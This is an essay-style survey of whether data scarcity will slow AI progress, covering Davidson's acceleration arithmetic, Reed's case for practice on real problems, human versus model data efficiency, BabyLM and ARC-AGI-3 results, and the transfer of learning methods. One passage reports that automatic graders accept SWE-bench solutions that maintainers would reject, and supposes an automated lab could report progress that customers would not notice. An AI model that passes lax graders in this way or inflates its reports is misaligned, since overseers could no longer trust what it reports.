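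He also argues that they won't prevent progress from accelerating, because each handicap is about the same at every stage. Suppose the first major advance takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, giving 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months. If data problems make every step 1.5 times as long, the steps take 18, 12.6 and 8.8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. But if that multiplier grows by half at each stage, to 2.25 and then 3.375, the steps take 18, 18.9 and 19.8 months, and progress no longer accelerates. In this example, the multiplier has to grow by at least 43% per stage to stop the acceleration.

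The handicap could plausibly grow. The first new method can be explained in terms that human writing covers well, but the third may depend on two earlier methods that only machines have written about, and on any mistakes those machines made. Human experts will also be less able to check the work as it moves further beyond them. On the other hand, each generation of AI systems should be better at writing examples and learning from them. Davidson himself says the problem of obsolete data disappears once AI systems can learn new concepts without a mass of human writing, which would eliminate the handicap.

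TasteVal provides a small test of a related handicap. Hiding the score left the older Opus 4.5 with 40% of its multiplier and the newer Opus 5.0 with 49%, although the newer model was eight times as good with the score visible. That is closer to a constant handicap than a growing one. But the ranges are very wide, and both models learned from human data about methods that people had invented, so the result is weak evidence about systems that no longer use those methods.

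Davidson's argument also assumes that the steps would get shorter if there were no data problems. He says this assumption could fail if many improvements work only with larger training runs, which he counts as a shortage of computing power.

### The case for practice on real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that no one gets good at solving problems without a supply of real problems. For most kinds of work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it, so a model that could learn more from each example would still have no examples to learn from. Reed compares training on such descriptions to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games.

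Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because some of the information doesn't exist until people act. No one knows what customers will pay for until the customers choose. He gives the example of *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and his opponents ruin it within minutes. In Cotra and Narayanan's conversation, Narayanan likewise says that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations.

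This objection is weaker for AI research itself, which Reed thinks companies may well automate. They can run the experiments in their own data centres, and a model that predicts unseen text better has really improved in that respect. The objection is stronger when companies have to choose what to improve. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An automated laboratory that relied on such graders could report rapid progress that its customers would not notice.

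Davidson expects learning methods to carry over to new fields, but agrees that AI systems will still need data from real jobs. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries they could learn to automate most work within a year of the rapid progress in AI research. Where no records exist, even an excellent learner would have to get its experience by doing the job. Reed says this deployment can't be skipped, so much of their disagreement is about how long it would take.

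## Human learning: general ability from ordinary experience

People learn most jobs by doing them, with little practice. A new accountant is useful within a year or so, and nobody designed their childhood experience as training data. In his exchange with greghb, Kokotajlo called humans a proof of concept that general intelligence requires neither a vast amount of data nor data that is hard to get, because people become generally intelligent through ordinary life, books and conversation. If machines could learn the same way, developers would not need most of the data they now buy.

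### How much language a person gets

A child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates that the average college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is 310,000 to 1.1 million times the 12-year-old's exposure and 75,000 times the college-aged person's. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which in words is about 120,000 times the high estimate for the 12-year-old.

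These ratios exaggerate the gap in one way, because DeepSeek's model also learned law, chemistry and many languages from its text. For grammar alone, the gap may be small. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested a small model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which chose the grammatical sentence from pairs of nearly identical ones 74% of the time. The paper puts the model's training text at 1,000 to 10,000 times what a child needs. But *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 75% on the same test for a model with the old GPT-2 design, trained on ten passes through 100 million words. Most of the 300 billion tokens were evidently not needed for grammar.

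### What a child starts with

greghb thought the human example was misleading because the brain "comes highly optimized out of the box at birth". Evolution did that work over hundreds of millions of years, and a newly initialised transformer has had no such preparation. He agreed that an infant's brain plus an ordinary life produces general intelligence. But Cotra's forecast assumed transformers, which "don't know what to do with a lifetime of experience". Anyone who hopes for a learner as good as an infant is predicting better algorithms, and that is a different forecast from one about computing power.

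Evolution can't have stored much content in the brain directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which is at most 750 megabytes, far less than the parameters of a large language model take up. People must inherit mostly a compact recipe for building a good learner, along with some instincts. A short recipe can still take an enormous search to find, so the genome's small size doesn't settle how hard it would be for researchers to find one.

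Kokotajlo gave two answers. Researchers might study the brain and "copy evolution's homework", or they might discover that most of the brain's complexity is unnecessary. He had argued for the second at length earlier in 2021, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which compares AI with the invention of flight. In the 1890s a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar for miles without flapping. Aeroplanes flew anyway, at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Some of the birds' tricks turned out to be unnecessary, and others, such as steering, were easy enough.

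He also explained why brains would be complicated even if a simple design worked. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to kill the young. Evolution therefore strongly favored clever designs that needed fewer neurons and less experience, while an engineer can simply build a bigger network and train it for longer. Much of the brain's structure may also be there to make people want food, status and children, which has nothing to do with ability.

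So a sceptic who points out that people learn from less data must also show that transformative AI needs this ability and that developers won't get it soon. Kokotajlo sketched such an argument himself. In it, an AI that learned slowly to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and business conditions would change before the AI had finished learning. Larger networks learn more from each example, but on the current trend they might still learn less than people do, even after several more tenfold increases in size. He thought the argument was good but did not accept it yet, because he had not checked its premises and thought some of them were false.

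Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo called it weak evidence. His two answers also support different views of the data problem. The learning-method view is right if researchers can copy the brain's way of learning. If AI can instead do without the brain's efficiency, as aeroplanes do without a bird's, developers will still need a lot of data, and those who hold the effort view have to explain where it will come from. The mathematical proofs of 2026 favour the second answer for work that machines can check, but running a company, where each mistake costs money, is closer to the case he worried about.

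### Observers and their environments

Ngo's objection concerns the environment in which intelligence evolved, not the brain. Animals might evolve general intelligence on one in ten of the planets that have them, or on one in a billion. If the universe has enough such planets, intelligent beings will exist in either case, and all of them will find that their own environment was suitable for evolving intelligence. Human existence therefore shows that suitable environments are possible, but not that they are common. Philosophers dispute this step. Under the self-indication assumption, one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so human existence would be strong evidence for the one-in-ten case.

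Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which another species has as many neurons as a human, with no increase in the brain's size, weight or energy use. Its body stays fixed and only its brain evolves. If environments that produce general intelligence are common, many species should be able to do advanced mathematics after a hundred million years or so. Ngo expected that most would not. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from language, or can't handle complex tools. Others would soon exploit their neighbours so well that more intelligence wouldn't help them. Human ancestors had large groups, dexterous fingers, long childhoods, cooked food and a need to coordinate hunts, but nobody knows which of these mattered.

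The experiment doesn't completely avoid observer selection. Chimpanzees share most of human history, so whatever luck helped humans probably helped them too. A commenter summed up the argument by saying that elephants had not evolved human-level intelligence despite large brains and social lives. Ngo corrected the summary, saying that this is weak evidence because, if elephants had evolved such intelligence, they would now be asking the same question about primates. The argument has to claim that elephants *wouldn't* evolve it, not just that they *didn't*, and nobody can test that claim.

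Observer selection weakens the inference from evolution much more than the inference from childhood. Evolution produced human intelligence once, but billions of children have since acquired language and general reasoning, in homes from hunter-gatherer camps to city flats. A learner with a human brain evidently needs few special features in its environment. If Ngo and greghb are both right, rare conditions were needed to produce the learner, but a developer who had such a learner could train it on quite ordinary data.

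Karnofsky thought even the first stage might need only simple ingredients, mainly AI systems that compete with one another. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing itself, which shows that competition can work within a game. But it learned nothing else, however strong its opponent became, and many social animals compete with their own kind without learning mathematics. Competition is therefore not enough without a world in which general ability helps to win.

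Simulating a rich enough world might take more computation than simulating the minds in it. Cotra estimated that animal brains performed about 10^25 operations a second over 10^16 seconds of evolution, or 10^41 in all. This counts the neurons but not the weather, plants and physics that they responded to. A defender of the estimate calculated that simulating the environment could use 4 × 10^24 operations a second without changing the total much. That allows about 10^12 operations a second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of land or sea, which one good graphics card can supply. But giving every nematode worm its own graphics card would multiply the total by about ten million.

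Critics replied that animals move from one square to the next, so the squares can't run independently, and that nobody knows how detailed the world has to be. If Karnofsky is right, the problem mostly goes away, because the part of each agent's environment that takes the most computation is other agents, which the estimate already includes. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Developers have so far avoided the extra computation by training on text, which takes almost no computing power to supply to a model.

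### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM competition tests how much a machine can learn from 100 million words. Its 2025 results support both sides. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but fell short of that model and of people on tests of understanding. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) scored 78% on grammar, but 55% on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%, and 22% on a test of tracking which objects were in which boxes, where guessing gives 20%.

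Children learn about boxes by putting things in them, so the missing knowledge may not be in the text. Adding pictures hasn't fixed this. The 2025 competition's only entry trained on images and captions did worse than the organisers' existing models, though captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects.

The competition also roughly measures progress in learning methods. New designs and training objectives helped more than the popular practice of presenting easy text before hard text. But no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' versions of the previous year's winner.

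Children may do better partly because they get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ.

If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1. Estimates from five datasets in three languages ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose the odds that a child says a particular word are 1 to 1,000 at 12 months. By 24 months, the odds double if κ is 1, giving a 0.2% chance that the child says it, but rise 2,048-fold if κ is 11, giving a 67% chance. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

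Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1. Part of the difference from children could be that children's brains and mouths mature, since parents can report only the words a child says. The rest may be learning to learn, where the words and grammar a child already knows make the next word easier to learn. Frank's statistical fit can't separate these explanations.

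Developers have made faster progress when they use far more computing power on the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes the "slowrun" benchmark, which limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text but leaves computing power essentially unlimited. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that, within weeks, a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold gain in data efficiency is about twice what Kim and colleagues estimated for general text in 2025.

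The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 5 million parameters for 100 million tokens, so the Q Labs group had 3,600 times as many parameters as the rule recommends. The brain's ratio is even higher, with something like 100 trillion synapses for 100 million words. But a tenfold reduction in data removes only one of the five or six powers of ten between the models and a child.

### Learning within a prompt

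A trained model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the mechanism behind this kind of learning appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times as many as a child encounters. Pretraining may therefore give models some of the learning ability that evolution gave people, which fits Karnofsky's guess that fast learning would need long training first.

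ARC-AGI-3 tests this general ability with small puzzle games that have no instructions. A player sees a coloured grid and a few possible actions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Players score 100% if they finish every level in no more actions than people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000. EconoTimes reported in October that it scored 99.9% with a different setup.

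Some of the earlier failures were memory failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it as it grew. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. With this method, models from before GPT-6 scored about 99% on the public games without further training.

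These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that current models can't learn from a little experience. On new games with simple rules, the models now need about as few actions as people do. But the score doesn't count how much the model thinks between actions, and developers may have trained on similar games. A job also takes months to learn, and a prompt can hold only a limited amount of that experience.

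*EdgeBench* (2026) provides some evidence on longer learning. ByteDance gave agents 134 real-world tasks and found that average performance kept rising with time spent in the environment, along an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. Such a curve eventually flattens, and each further gain takes a multiple of the time already spent.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared learning in the prompt with adjusting parameters. A language model acting as an expert commented on another model's work, and a grader learned from the comments. Putting the comments in the grader's prompt reduced expert supervision by a factor of up to 50 but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Adjusting the grader's parameters reduced supervision by a factor of up to 20 and achieved nearly all of the improvement. The study covered only two tasks,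 but the trade-off suggests that prompts cannot yet fully replace training.

### Whether a learning method carries over

Davidson predicts in an essay for Forethought that AI systems will close the remaining gap themselves. They would develop a more efficient way of learning inside a data centre, on digital tasks, and then use it on real jobs. He gives four possible routes: better training from scratch, better learning within the prompt, more use of synthetic data, or a new approach. He admits that it is unclear how much more efficient language model training has become so far.

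His plan depends on the claim that learning methods transfer even though trained networks don't. Besides AlphaZero, he cites the transformer, which its inventors developed for language and which now also handles sound, images and robot control. His most striking example is human learning, which evolved for life on the savanna but also lets people learn string theory.

The examples are real, but they are a biased sample, because people remember the methods that spread and forget those that didn't, such as Cyc's specialised reasoners. AlphaZero also needed exact rules, a clear winner and tens of millions of practice games, so it transfers only to problems that can supply all three. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has the same limit, and research projects have no known answers to check against. Ngo's argument applies to the human example too, because only creatures whose learning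 extended to abstract questions could discuss it.

Still, a weaker form of the claim seems right, because general methods have been adapted to different kinds of data many times with modest changes. Forethought also proposes a sensible test, developing a method on mathematics and code and then trying it on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. Developers could do this now. Success would show that the method works on unfamiliar material, but not that it works without quick feedback.

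A good learner would still need experience of each job, and Davidson's recording plan is meant to supply it. Recording 1,000 people for four months would yield 333 years of experience, which he rounds to 300. If a person takes a year to learn the job, that is about 300 times as much experience as a person needs. Davidson assumes a learner as efficient as a human, for which this would be plenty. A learner 100,000 times less efficient would need about 300 times more experience than the recordings hold. Present systems are probably somewhere in between, because they start from a pretrained model and don't have to learn the language along with the job.

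Three hundred years of work recorded in four-month pieces would also differ from a recording of one long career. No recording would include both a decision and a consequence that came nine months later, and a recording of an accountant from May to August would not show them closing the books for the year. The recordings would more often show experienced people avoiding problems than beginners recovering from them, a gap that robot developers had to fill with corrections. For roles that only one person holds, Davidson expects AI to learn by shadowing that person, which would take longer.

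Davidson suggests that AI companies could win over reluctant employers by paying them more than their trade secrets are worth to them, perhaps in shares, or by training a separate model for each employer that only that employer can use. Employers seem more likely to accept the second arrangement, but each model would then learn from one company's records, and few companies have 1,000 people in the same job.
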